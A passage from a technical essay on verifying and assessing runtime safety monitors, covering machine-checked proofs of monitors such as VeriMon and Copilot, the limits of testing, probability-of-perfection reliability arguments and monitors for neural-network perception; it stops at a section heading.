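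Copilot's compiler turns each specification into a C program. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)*, Scott, Dodds and colleagues (2023) describe a verifier that runs alongside the compiler. It produces a new proof for each monitor, rather than a single proof that the compiler is always correct. Each proof shows that the compiled program and the specification give equivalent outputs on equivalent inputs, and that they either crash in the same circumstances or cannot crash. As in the burner proof, the argument goes step by step, but here the invariant links the program's state to the specification's. According to the tool's documentation, *Copilot Verifier* on Hackage, a simulator runs the program on symbols instead of numbers, and SMT solvers check the resulting conditions. Goodloe, Perez and Scott, in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*,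 say that NASA can now certify Copilot's monitors as safety-critical flight software.

Francalanza and Seychell prove that their two requirements hold for monitors written in the language Erlang and made of several processes that run at once. The order in which these processes take their turns can vary, so a monitor might catch a violation in one run and miss the same violation in another. Their proof covers every possible order. However, the monitor reads a record of the system's messages after the fact, so its alarm can come late.

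Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model*, verifies a monitor for teams of AI agents that share data. In one example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the 14th. Khan formally defines four faults like this and proves that the detectors, written in Rust, flag exactly the logs that contain them. The tool Verus automatically checks the 24 conditions that make up this proof, out of 274 in the whole project.

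*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for a robot that works beside people. The monitor uses distance, speed, contact force and an emergency signal to assign one of four risk levels, then lets the robot continue, slows it down, stops it or makes an emergency stop. Rashid uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that the robot continues unrestricted only at the lowest risk level, and that the monitor always chooses the mildest action its policy allows. This is a small theorem, because there are only four levels and four actions. It holds for any choice of thresholds, even a stopping distance of one centimetre, so it is good evidence that the action suits the assessed risk but no evidence that the monitor assesses the danger correctly. Rashid ran the monitor on seven made-up scenarios, without a robot or live sensors.

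These proofs stop at different levels:

| Monitor | Lowest level the proof covers | Next step, which it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| VeriMon | Algorithm in Isabelle | Export to OCaml |
| Lola with annotations | Specification | Translation into a program |
| Copilot with its verifier | LLVM code, between C and machine code | Translation into machine code |
| Francalanza and Seychell's monitors | Mathematical model of part of Erlang | The real Erlang system |
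| Khan's detectors | Rust source code | Rust compiler |
| LeanSafeHRC | Executable definitions in Lean | Lean's compiler |

None of them covers the machine code that the processor runs. Schneider and colleagues note that VeriPhy, the earlier project on a small robot, goes further because it ends with a verified compiler.

### Disturbing the system

A sound and complete monitor can still cause harm by interfering with the system it monitors. A monitor inserted into a control program uses some of that program's time, which may make a brake command miss its deadline. Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2012), in *Copilot*, therefore require that a monitor not change the system's behaviour or timing unless the system has violated its specification. Copilot's monitors run as separate tasks and read the system's variables at set times.

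A monitor that reads a variable at set times can raise false alarms and miss real faults. Pike and colleagues give the example of a variable that should repeat the values 0, 1, 1. If the variable correctly takes the values 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 but the monitor misses the second 0, it receives 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and raises a false alarm. If the variable takes the faulty values 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 but the monitor reads the first 1 twice, it receives 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and misses the fault. Pike and colleagues argue that such false alarms cannot happen when the system and the monitor share a clock and a fixed schedule. The monitor can still miss faults, because a program that has fallen behind its schedule may happen to show the right values whenever the monitor reads them.

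Non-interference has the weakest proofs of the three guarantees. Goodloe would like a theorem that covers the system and its monitor together, but reports that the Copilot group had no general theory of this. The group relies on aircraft operating systems that give each program its own memory and time slots, so a monitor that crashes or overruns cannot affect the flight software. This does not stop several monitors from raising the alarm at once and starting conflicting emergency manoeuvres, which may be dangerous even if each monitor is correct.

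The system can also interfere with the monitor. Francalanza and Seychell point out that a program stuck in an endless loop may prevent the monitor from making progress. The monitor would then report nothing even though something has gone wrong.

### Faults found by comparison

A verified monitor can serve as a reference for testing others. Schneider and colleagues gave VeriMon and two unverified monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, the same random rules and traces. For each combination of rule size and number of variables, they generated 1,000 rules and four traces per rule.

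MonPoly had two errors. It reported a violation at a position beyond the end of the trace, and it gave wrong results for one form of rule handled by heavily optimised code. DejaVu differed from VeriMon in three milder ways. It could not read some rules, it interpreted others in an unusual way that its developers had documented, and it raised no alarm on a trace without event P(24) when the rule amounted to "event P(24) is present".

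Basin and colleagues repeated the exercise with VeriMon+ and found five more classes of deviation in MonPoly:

- Two classes delayed the output. In one of them, MonPoly gave no result until two successive readings were more than one time unit apart, so a steady stream of readings could delay the result for ever.
- One class came mostly from different definitions of sums and similar operations, although it also led the researchers to a crash.
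- Two classes gave wrong results, one for minimums and maximums over a time window and the other for rules with an empty time window.

Hydra had one class of late output, and Basin and colleagues report no discrepancies in the fourth tool, Aerial. Across the two studies, there were eleven kinds of discrepancy in three of the four tools.

These numbers are not failure rates, because the rules were random and some of the faults may affect only rules that nobody would write. But the faults were in tools that specialists had built and published as reliable, so a good reputation is weak evidence that a monitor is correct. The comparison could also have missed faults, because VeriMon uses MonPoly's unverified parser, the part that reads in the rule. If the parser misread a rule, both monitors would check the same wrong rule and agree.

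Similarly, Goodloe reports that tests on random programs found several bugs in Copilot's early monitor generator, and that another tool later found a division by zero in a monitor.

### What the proofs leave outside

The largest gap in these proofs is that they don't show whether the specification is right, as with the 1.1-second braking rule. In Goodloe's example, an expert wants a self-driving car not to hit pedestrians. An engineer might turn this into "keep five metres from any object in the vehicle's path", but no proof about the monitor can show that this is what the expert wanted.

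The proofs also do not establish that the readings are accurate. Goodloe recommends asking early whether each quantity can be observed and whether it arrives in the right coordinate system, because in the Copilot group's experience such questions often delayed or stopped a project. Suppose the braking monitor from earlier, which raises the alarm at 50 metres, receives distances in feet. It then raises the alarm at 50 feet, about 15 metres, and still meets its specification.

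Computer arithmetic differs from the arithmetic in most proofs. The aircraft rule contains the square root of *d*² − 25, where *d* is the distance between the aircraft in nautical miles. If they are already only four miles apart, the computer must take the square root of −9. In standard floating-point arithmetic the result is a special value called "not a number", and testing whether anything is greater or less than this value always gives "false". In Copilot's version, "false" means that the planned manoeuvre is not safe, so the error happens to make the monitor more cautious. If the engineer had written the same comparison as a test for danger, the monitor would have raised no alarm after the aircraft had come too close. Goodloe's team used tools that warn about such values, and had to add the realistic ranges of position and speed by hand.

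The compiler may introduce errors even if the source code is proved correct. The Copilot group tried CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, but CompCert did not support many of the processors in their experiments. The processor can also fail, for example when a voltage spike changes a stored value, and a proof about the program cannot prevent that. If the monitor and the system share a power supply, one fault can disable both.

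Most of the proofs measure time in steps rather than seconds, so they don't guarantee that alarms arrive on time. If VeriMon can process 4,000 events per second but receives 5,000, then after an hour it has 3.6 million events waiting, and its alarms are correct but 15 minutes late. Copilot avoids part of this problem by generating monitors that take a constant amount of time per step, but engineers still have to show that the schedule gives them enough time to run.

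Some proofs depend on conditions that fail in ordinary use. Khan's detectors are complete only if an AI model always produces the same output from the same input, as happens when a system replays recorded runs. Otherwise Khan claims only soundness. Khan also verifies systems meant to prevent the out-of-date booking, but the proof for one of them requires every operation to write to the shared data. On a test workload in which some operations only read, 3 per cent of the faults got through.

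### Who checks the checker?

A proof checker is also a program and can have bugs. If engineers need a proof because they cannot trust the monitor program, they seem to need another proof for the checker, and then one for whatever checked that proof. No such chain can end in certainty. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

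The usual reply is that the chain can end in a small program. Isabelle, for example, accepts a proof only if every step passes through its kernel, which applies the basic rules of logic. The software around the kernel, which searches for proofs and helps people write them, is much larger, but a bug there can at worst prevent someone from finding a proof. Mathematicians and engineers in unrelated fields have also tested the same kernel for years. A kernel bug could hide a fault in a monitor only by letting through a false step in the proof that covers the fault. This is possible but much less likely than an ordinary bug in an unverified monitor.

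The reply is weaker for proofs that rely on SMT solvers, such as those made with Lola's annotations, Copilot's verifier or Verus. A solver is a large program, and in normal use these tools accept its answers without checking them with a small kernel. Khan lists two axioms and an assumption about locks as everything the proof takes on trust. These are the proof's own assumptions, and a user also has to trust Verus, its solver and the Rust compiler.

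Another approach is to check each verdict instead of the whole monitor. WhyMon, an unverified monitor, produces an explanation with every verdict in the form of a small proof. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2024) presents a verified program that checks these explanations. As in Sha's sorting example, a complicated program does the work and a simple one checks it. The developers can then optimise WhyMon without redoing the proof. But when the checker rejects an explanation, the operator learns only that WhyMon has made a mistake, not whether there is a hazard. The checker also cannot help if WhyMon crashes before producing an explanation.

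A fault is more likely to lie in the unproved code around a verified monitor than in the kernel. VeriMon needed about 130 lines of unverified code to connect the verified part to MonPoly's parsers, and VeriMon+ needed about 170. A person also has to check that the proof establishes the right statement, because the kernel can't. If VeriMon's definition of what a rule means were wrong, Isabelle would still accept a proof that the monitor follows it. The published definition has seven clauses, which an expert can check far more easily than the 2,800 lines of OCaml generated from the proof.

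## Testing and the probability that a monitor is perfect

Engineers test even verified programs, because tests of a finished monitor exercise much of what a proof leaves out, including the compiled code and the processor. But passing a finite number of tests does not show that a monitor will never fail, and confirming the failure rates that aircraft need by testing would take impractically long.

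### How far failure-free tests go

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the lifetime of an aircraft type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, converts this requirement into a failure rate. If the type has a hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they fly about ten million hours in total. If ten subsystems could each fail catastrophically in ten ways, each of those hundred failures may occur only about once in a billion hours.

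In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait for its first failure is ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time reduces the wait to 114 years.

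A program usually fails less often as developers remove its faults, but extrapolating from this trend may not save enough testing time. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from one program, which failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued and the program handled ten inputs per second, it would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it reduces the failure rate by less. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

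Missed alarms are easier to test for than one would expect from these figures, because testers can simulate emergencies much faster than they occur. A monitor that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of passing 4,600 independent tests, so if a monitor passes them all, testers can be 99 per cent confident that it fails less often than that. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once per million demands takes 4.6 million tests, which may be feasible in a simulator. False alarms are harder to rule out, because a monitor may take ten readings a second for years with no hazard present, and any reading could trigger one.

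The tests must also resemble real use. Pike, Niller and Wegmann (2011), in *Runtime Verification for Ultra-Critical Systems*, ran millions of randomly generated programs through Copilot's compiler and an interpreter to check that the outputs agreed. This is strong evidence about programs like the random ones, but the monitors engineers write may differ from them. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter, adds that the software must stay unchanged throughout, so an update restarts the count of failure-free hours. Under the industrial standard the chapter discusses, supporting even a modest claim of 100,000 hours without failure requires nearly 500,000 failure-free hours.

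Testers also have to know the right verdict in each test. This is easy on a test track, where they put the steel plate on the road themselves, and harder with recorded drives. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in a later newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap computers have made very large simulated test campaigns possible. The main doubt may then be whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are right. If that program shares a blind spot with the monitor, as the checker for the airline and retail agents did, more tests will not reveal it.

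Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer knows only that a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance of it surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 per cent. The observer can draw a much stronger conclusion from the same test only if they already had good reason to trust the system.

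### Starting from a belief in perfection

Suppose that, before any tests, an assessor is 90 per cent sure from the evidence that a monitor is perfect. Imagine 1,000 monitors with equally good evidence, 900 of them perfect, that each undergo 4,600 tests. All 900 perfect monitors pass every test. If each imperfect one fails on one demand in 1,000, only about one of the 100 passes them all. That leaves about 901 passing monitors, one of them imperfect, so the assessor's doubt falls from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. But if each imperfect monitor fails only once in a million demands, nearly all 100 pass, and the doubt stays near 10 per cent.

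| An imperfect monitor fails on | Chance that it passes 4,600 tests | Doubt about perfection afterwards | Chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 demand in 4,600 | 37% | 3.9% | 1 in 117,000 |
| 1 demand in a million | 99.5% | 9.96% | 1 in 10 million |

The last column is the doubt multiplied by the failure rate. It is highest in the middle row because a monitor that fails more often would probably have failed a test, and one that fails less often is unlikely to fail on the next demand. The assessor can therefore put the chance of failure on the next demand at no more than 1 in 117,000 without knowing how often an imperfect monitor would fail. An observer with no prior belief in perfection could claim only about 1 in 4,600. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues develop this kind of cautious reasoning from an expert's limited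 statement of confidence in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

The advantage shrinks as the monitor's expected life grows. Over the next 4,600 demands, the chance of at least one failure is at most 2.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the observer with no prior belief. Over a hundred million demands it could be almost 10 per cent, since a monitor that fails once in a million demands would almost certainly fail at least once. The tests do little to rule out such a monitor, so confidence that the monitor will never fail has to come mainly from the evidence behind the original 90 per cent.

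Reliability claims become harder to support as a system's expected life grows. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) considers an operator who wants to be 99 per cent sure of no failures. For a life of 100 demands, the system can fail on no more than about one demand in 10,000. For 10,000 demands, the limit is about one in a million. An assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the system is perfect can be at least that sure of no failures over a life of any length.

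### Why failure and imperfection can multiply

The probability of imperfection has another use when a second system can also prevent the harm. At Sizewell B, either of two systems can shut down the reactor, so a dangerous failure requires both to fail on the same demand. If each fails on one demand in 1,000, both will fail on one demand in a million only if their failures are independent. They may not be, because some demands are harder than others for both systems.

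For example, suppose that one demand in 100 is hard, and that each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. On a hard demand, both fail with probability 1/10 × 1/10, so they fail together on one demand in 10,000 overall. This is a hundred times the rate of one in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

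Experiments confirm that such dependence occurs. In one described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. Experiments cannot show that failures are independent in very reliable systems. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably show no joint failure. The tester might then assume independence and underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about a thousand.

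Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by replacing one of the two failures with an imperfection. Channel A is the complicated system, which fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability *pA*. Channel B is the simple one, which is imperfect with probability *pB*. To begin with, they treat both numbers as known. On any demand there are four possible cases:

| Case | Chance that the whole system fails |
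|---|---|
| A succeeds, B is perfect | 0 |
| A succeeds, B is imperfect | 0 |
| A fails, B is perfect | 0, because B shuts down the reactor |
| A fails, B is imperfect | Unknown, but at most 1 |

The chance of a system failure is the sum over the four cases of the chance of the case times the figure in the table. Only the last case contributes, so:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

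= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= *pA* × *pB*

The second line is the ordinary rule for the probability that two events both occur. The third requires that B's imperfection not change the chance that A fails on this demand. Littlewood and Rushby argue that it does not, because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. B can be thought of as drawn at random from all the channels the same developers might have built for this job, and the demand as drawn separately from all the demands the reactor might present. If one channel in 100 is imperfect and A fails on one demand in 1,000, then one pair in 100,000 combines an imperfect channel with a demand on which A fails.

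Failures of A and B are not independent, because both depend on the same demand. If A fails, the demand is more likely to be hard, so B is more likely to fail too. The two-channel system still has this dependence, which is included in the unknown figure in the last row of the table, the chance that an imperfect B fails on a demand on which A has failed. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst possible value, 1, so they never need to measure it. The resulting bound may be far too pessimistic, since an imperfect B might handle nearly all the demands on which A fails.

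The argument would not work if pB were the probability that B's proof of correctness is flawed. A channel with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong, so the third row of the table would no longer be zero.

### Faults common to both channels

In practice nobody knows *pA* or *pB*, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks the company that built both channels is equally likely to have been careful or careless. Both numbers are close to zero if it was careful, but *pA* is 2 in 1,000 and *pB* is 2 in 100 if it was careless. The average values of *pA* and *pB* are then about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and multiplying these averages gives 1 in 100,000. But *pA* × *pB* is 4 in 100,000 if the company was careless and almost zero otherwise, so its average is about 2 in 100,000, twice the product of the averages.

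Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is something that the channels share, such as a sensor or a misunderstood requirement. They gather all these worries into one number, *C*, and assume that with probability *C* channel A is certain to fail and channel B is certain to be imperfect. If the remaining beliefs about the two channels are independent, the bound becomes

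P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *PA* × *PB*

where *PA* and *PB* are the assessor's average estimates when there is no such common fault.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *PA* and 10⁻² for *PB* as plausible values. Multiplying the last two gives 10⁻⁵, and adding *C* gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, a later set of slides by Rushby, uses 10⁻³ for *PB* as well. This makes the imperfection ten times less likely but only reduces the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because the common causes have not changed.

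The value of *C* comes partly from a British practice called a claim limit. British assessors often refuse to accept a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, whatever the evidence, because some doubt about the basic requirements always remains. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be credible for genuine common causes, but they choose 10⁻⁵ so that *C* also covers any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs. In the example of the careless company, that link alone would account for all of the 10⁻⁵.

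This puts some official targets out of reach. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of Sizewell B needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and the system proposed for a newer British reactor design needs 10⁻⁹. With *C* at 10⁻⁵, the bound is at least 10,000 times too high for the newer target, even if channel B is certain to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby leave open whether people should distrust such targets or look for a less crude way to handle common causes.

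Burns and Littlewood argue in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that an assessor's beliefs about two channels can sometimes be independent if they are based on different kinds of evidence. They consider only missed deadlines. Engineers measure how long channel A's tasks take, but calculate an upper limit for channel B's tasks from models of the program and the processor. Burns and Littlewood assume that the deadlines themselves are right, since a deadline that is too late for safety would defeat both channels.

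### Missed and false alarms in a monitored system

A monitor watches a system that runs all the time, whereas a reactor's second channel acts only on demand, so Littlewood and Rushby use failures per hour instead of failures per demand. The earlier argument still applies if "A fails on this demand" becomes "A violates a safety property in the next instant". The rate of dangerous failures that the monitor misses is therefore at most A's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

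False alarms come from the monitor alone, because the working system cannot raise one. A perfect monitor raises none, so their rate is at most the rate for an imperfect monitor multiplied by the probability that it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby use separate probabilities of imperfection for the two kinds of failure, since a monitor could be incapable of missing a violation and still raise false alarms. Faults in shared parts, such as sensors, add to both rates:

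Missed alarms per hour ≤ *M*₁ + *FA* × *PB*₁

False alarms per hour ≤ *M*₂ + *FB* × *PB*₂

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the rates due to shared parts, and *FA* is the failure rate of the working system. *FB* is the false-alarm rate of a monitor that is imperfect in that respect, and *PB*₁ and *PB*₂ are the two probabilities of imperfection. If a missed alarm costs *c*₁ and a false alarm *c*₂, the total risk per hour is

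Risk ≤ *c*₁ × (*M*₁ + *FA* × *PB*₁) + *c*₂ × (*M*₂ + *FB* × *PB*₂)

Suppose a working system fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and each such failure costs £100 million if nobody catches it. Suppose also that *PB*₁ is 1 in 1,000, that false alarms occur once in a million hours, and that there are no shared parts.

| Source of risk | Rate per hour | Cost each time | Risk per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
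| Dangerous failures without a monitor | 10⁻⁵ | £100 million | £1,000 |
| Missed alarms with a monitor | 10⁻⁸ | £100 million | £1 |
| False alarms that cause a brief check | 10⁻⁶ | £10,000 | 1p |
| False alarms that cause a serious incident | 10⁻⁶ | £10 million | £10 |

A modest claim that the monitor is perfect greatly lowers the estimated rate of missed alarms, because the probability of imperfection multiplies a rate that is already low. False alarms have no such low rate to start from, since the monitor can raise one at any moment of normal operation. If an imperfect monitor might raise a false alarm every hour, keeping the rate to one in a million hours requires a probability of imperfection, *PB*₂, of one in a million. False alarms can therefore require a stronger claim of perfection than missed alarms do, even when each one does less harm.

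Littlewood and Rushby suggest two ways to relax the requirement. The first is to test the monitor in normal operation. If the tests show that even an imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm no more than once in 1,000 hours, a *PB*₂ of 1 in 1,000 is enough. The second is to make the response to an alarm less drastic. In one of their two Airbus cases, a false fuel warning would only have sent the pilots to a checklist. In the other, an automatic reset blanked the pilots' instruments during a stall.

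Shared parts can easily add more risk than the monitor's own imperfection. If 1 in 100 of the dangerous failures in the table came from a bad sensor that also gave the monitor wrong readings, *M*₁ would be 10⁻⁷ per hour and would add £10 to the hourly risk, ten times as much as the other missed alarms. Poor fidelity has the same effect. If the monitored property does not cover 1 in 100 of the dangerous failures, even a perfect monitor misses them. In both cases, a better sensor or property would reduce the risk far more than another proof about the program.

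### "Multiply the claims and add the doubts"

To use the bound with *C*, the assessor has to put a number on common causes, which is difficult. Littlewood and Rushby describe an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo, whose motto is "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that channel A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that channel B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the claims gives a failure probability below 1 in 100 million. The doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15 per cent, which leaves the assessor 85 per cent confident in that figure.

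If both claims are true, the product bound holds. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the two doubts, even if the doubts are linked, so the assessor does not need to assume independence.

However, the result gives no limit on the failure probability if one of the claims is false. The system could then fail on every demand, so with a doubt of 15 per cent the assessor can guarantee only that the overall chance of failure is below about 15 per cent. To reach the earlier figure of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the two doubts would have to total less than 2 × 10⁻⁵. The method is more useful for showing how much confidence to place in a claim than for calculating the chance of an accident.

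Later work has tried to rely on weaker beliefs. Zhao and colleagues also consider "quasi-perfect" software, which is close enough to perfect for a given practical purpose. If a shutdown system will receive 1,000 demands in its life and fails on one in a billion, the chance that it ever fails is one in a million. An operator would hardly care whether that system was perfect, and no feasible test could show whether it was. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* acknowledges that some of its results are very conservative, and suggests that they could serve as warnings to engineers and regulators who face claims based on looser reasoning.

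### Where would the numbers come from?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to assign a probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby concede that there is no experience in assessing such values, and say they chose 10⁻² for that reason. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought it would be quite difficult to assign a probability that a proof is wrong. They added that even knowing a proof was wrong would not help much, because the program might still have a very low failure rate or a very high one. Older attempts to predict reliability from data about how developers worked met a similar objection. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a document that gave no guidance on those methods because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

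Rushby replies by dividing the question into smaller ones. If the requirements are wrong, the whole safety case is in doubt, so he leaves that possibility out of the monitor's probability of imperfection. The three remaining possibilities are that engineers translated the requirements wrongly into logic, that the proof doesn't cover everything that matters, and that the proof tool accepted a false theorem. Rushby considers the first the most serious and the last the least, since he knows of no case where anyone relied on a false theorem from a major tool. He thinks an assessor could justify a probability of about 10⁻⁴ for each of the first two and 10⁻⁵ for the third. These add up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the total he aims for in his example.

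This is a useful list of what to check, but the figures are mostly judgement, and some of Rushby's own evidence suggests that they are optimistic. When researchers used tools to analyse a number of specifications that had been checked only by hand, they found flaws in most of them. Rushby proposes challenging each specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and looking for counterexamples to statements that should not. If half of all specifications start out flawed, these challenges would have to expose all but about 1 in 5,000 of the flawed ones to reduce the probability of a remaining flaw to 10⁻⁴. He cites no count of how many they expose.

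Assessors could instead look at the developers' record. If an assessor starts with no opinion of a method, and it has succeeded in all *n* similar projects so far, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes give the 90 per cent of the earlier example. Reaching 99 per cent, which corresponds to Littlewood and Rushby's 10⁻², takes 98 successes, and reaching Rushby's 10⁻⁴ takes 9,998. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody knows for certain which earlier products were perfect, only that they have not failed so far. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the software industry was not recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

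The case for using the probability anyway is that certification already relies on something like it. Under the aircraft software guidelines that Rushby discusses, developers must meet 57 objectives at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A. The corresponding failure rates are 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. The extra objective at Level A is a stricter criterion for test coverage, and it is hard to see why that should make failures a hundred times rarer. Rushby's explanation is that the objectives mostly concern correctness, so meeting more of them makes it more likely that the software has no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini agree that good practice is evidence of perfection rather than of any particular failure rate above zero.

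In his slides, Rushby considers two readings of the aircraft record that differ on how strong the evidence from certification is. In the first, Level A development reduces the probability of imperfection below 10⁻⁹. In the second, the true failure rate is nearer 10⁻⁷, and development contributes only a factor of 10⁻⁴, while extensive testing of whole aircraft contributes the other 10⁻³. He says he does not know which is true.

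It therefore seems defensible to put the probability that a small, verified monitor is imperfect at 10⁻², which would reduce missed alarms a hundredfold, apart from those due to shared parts. Claiming 10⁻⁴ means trusting expert judgement well beyond what any track record supports. Rushby leaves open whether anyone could justify 10⁻⁶, which can be needed to limit false alarms.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experiment to test the theory that turns an assessor's confidence that software is free of faults into a cautious prediction of how long it will run without failing. Counting faults in certified software would not be enough, because developers make critical software so carefully that they expect to find none after certification.

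## Experiments on monitors written by people or learned from data

Assessors have little historical data for quantifying a monitor's imperfection. Experiments can at least measure how many errors real monitors catch when the researchers already know the right answers. Most monitors in these experiments fall far short of perfection, and some recent ones do little better than rejecting results at random.

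### Checks written by programmers

A self-check is a test inside a program that examines a value and reports an error if the value cannot be right. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990), 24 programmers wrote self-checks for an aerospace application. Each programmer first designed checks from the written requirements alone, then added checks to a program someone else had written to those requirements. The programs came from Knight and Leveson's experiment on joint failures, so the researchers already knew many of the faults in them.

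Some programmers wrote much more effective checks than others. Some checks missed errors they could have caught because they were in the wrong place, for example before the step that went wrong. Many others reported errors that did not exist. Checks based on the requirements alone caught fewer errors than those checks combined with ones written after reading the code.

The self-checks also found faults that the earlier comparison of all the versions on a million random inputs had missed. That comparison used only the final answers, whereas a self-check can also examine a program's intermediate values. If two wrong intermediate values cancel out, the final answer is right, and only a check of those values can reveal the fault. A separate monitor, like the ones in a Simplex arrangement, is more independent of the program but has less access to its intermediate values.

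These were small programs in a university experiment, so the results are weak evidence of how often a professional's monitor would fail today. Engineers can now generate a monitor from its specification, which removes many coding errors. But somebody still has to decide what to check and at what point, and those were two of the things the programmers got wrong.

In *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005) later tested checks on a much larger sample of thousands of programs, written to the same specifications for a programming contest. The checks were most effective on unreliable programs and helped relatively little with the more reliable ones, probably because bad programs often give absurd answers, such as a negative distance, which are easy to catch. Once the programmer has removed those errors, the remaining wrong answers tend to look plausible.

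This makes it risky to measure a check on an early version of a program and rely on the figure later. Suppose a program fails on 1 input in 100 and its check catches 90 per cent of the failures, so 1 input in 1,000 causes an undetected failure. After debugging, the program fails on only 1 input in 10,000. An engineer who still assumes 90 per cent would expect 1 undetected failure in 100,000 inputs. If the check catches only 20 per cent of the remaining failures, the true rate is 1 in 12,500.

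### What a perception monitor can examine

Engineers train neural networks to find pedestrians because nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. For the same reason, nobody can write a simple check on the network's answer, so a monitor has to look for indirect signs that the answer may be wrong.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort these monitors by what they look for. Some check whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, such as daylight and a certain altitude range. These are usually hand-written rules about sensor readings, and engineers can verify them like any other program.

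Detectors of unfamiliar input compare a new image with the network's training images and reject it if it is too different. The image may differ in form, because of fog or a dirty lens, or in content, as when a kind of animal missing from the training data walks onto the road. Dario and colleagues consider content harder to check, because the detector must itself interpret the image.

Other monitors examine what the network does with an image. The simplest uses the confidence score that most networks attach to each answer and rejects answers with a low score. But neural networks are often very confident when they are wrong. Other monitors compare the answers of several networks, or look for answers that make no sense over time, such as a lorry that vanishes for one frame. Others, such as the boxes that Bensalem and colleagues propose, check the network's internal features.

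A monitor can also learn directly from a network's past errors. Engineers run the network on labelled images, note which ones it gets wrong, and train the monitor to predict such errors. This requires many examples of failure, and retraining the network changes which images it fails on.

### Unfamiliar input is not the same as wrong output

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would raise false alarms about a network's errors and miss some of them, because a network can be right about an image unlike its training data and wrong about an ordinary one. Adversarial attacks are an extreme example of the second case, because the attacker changes an image so slightly that it still looks normal to a person.

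Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, demonstrated the difference with a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. The network classified 79 per cent of the normal test pictures correctly. The researchers added copies with altered brightness and tried two monitors, both of which learned what typical training pictures look like. One monitor used the network's own internal features, and the other used features from a separate network that had learned to compress and reconstruct pictures.

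The monitor with the separate network was much better at detecting altered brightness than the one that used the monitored network's own features. It rejected 57 per cent of the wrong answers, but also 45 per cent of the right ones. The other monitor rejected 23 per cent of both the wrong and the right answers, which is no better than rejecting 23 per cent of all pictures at random.

### When can a detector learn what is unfamiliar?

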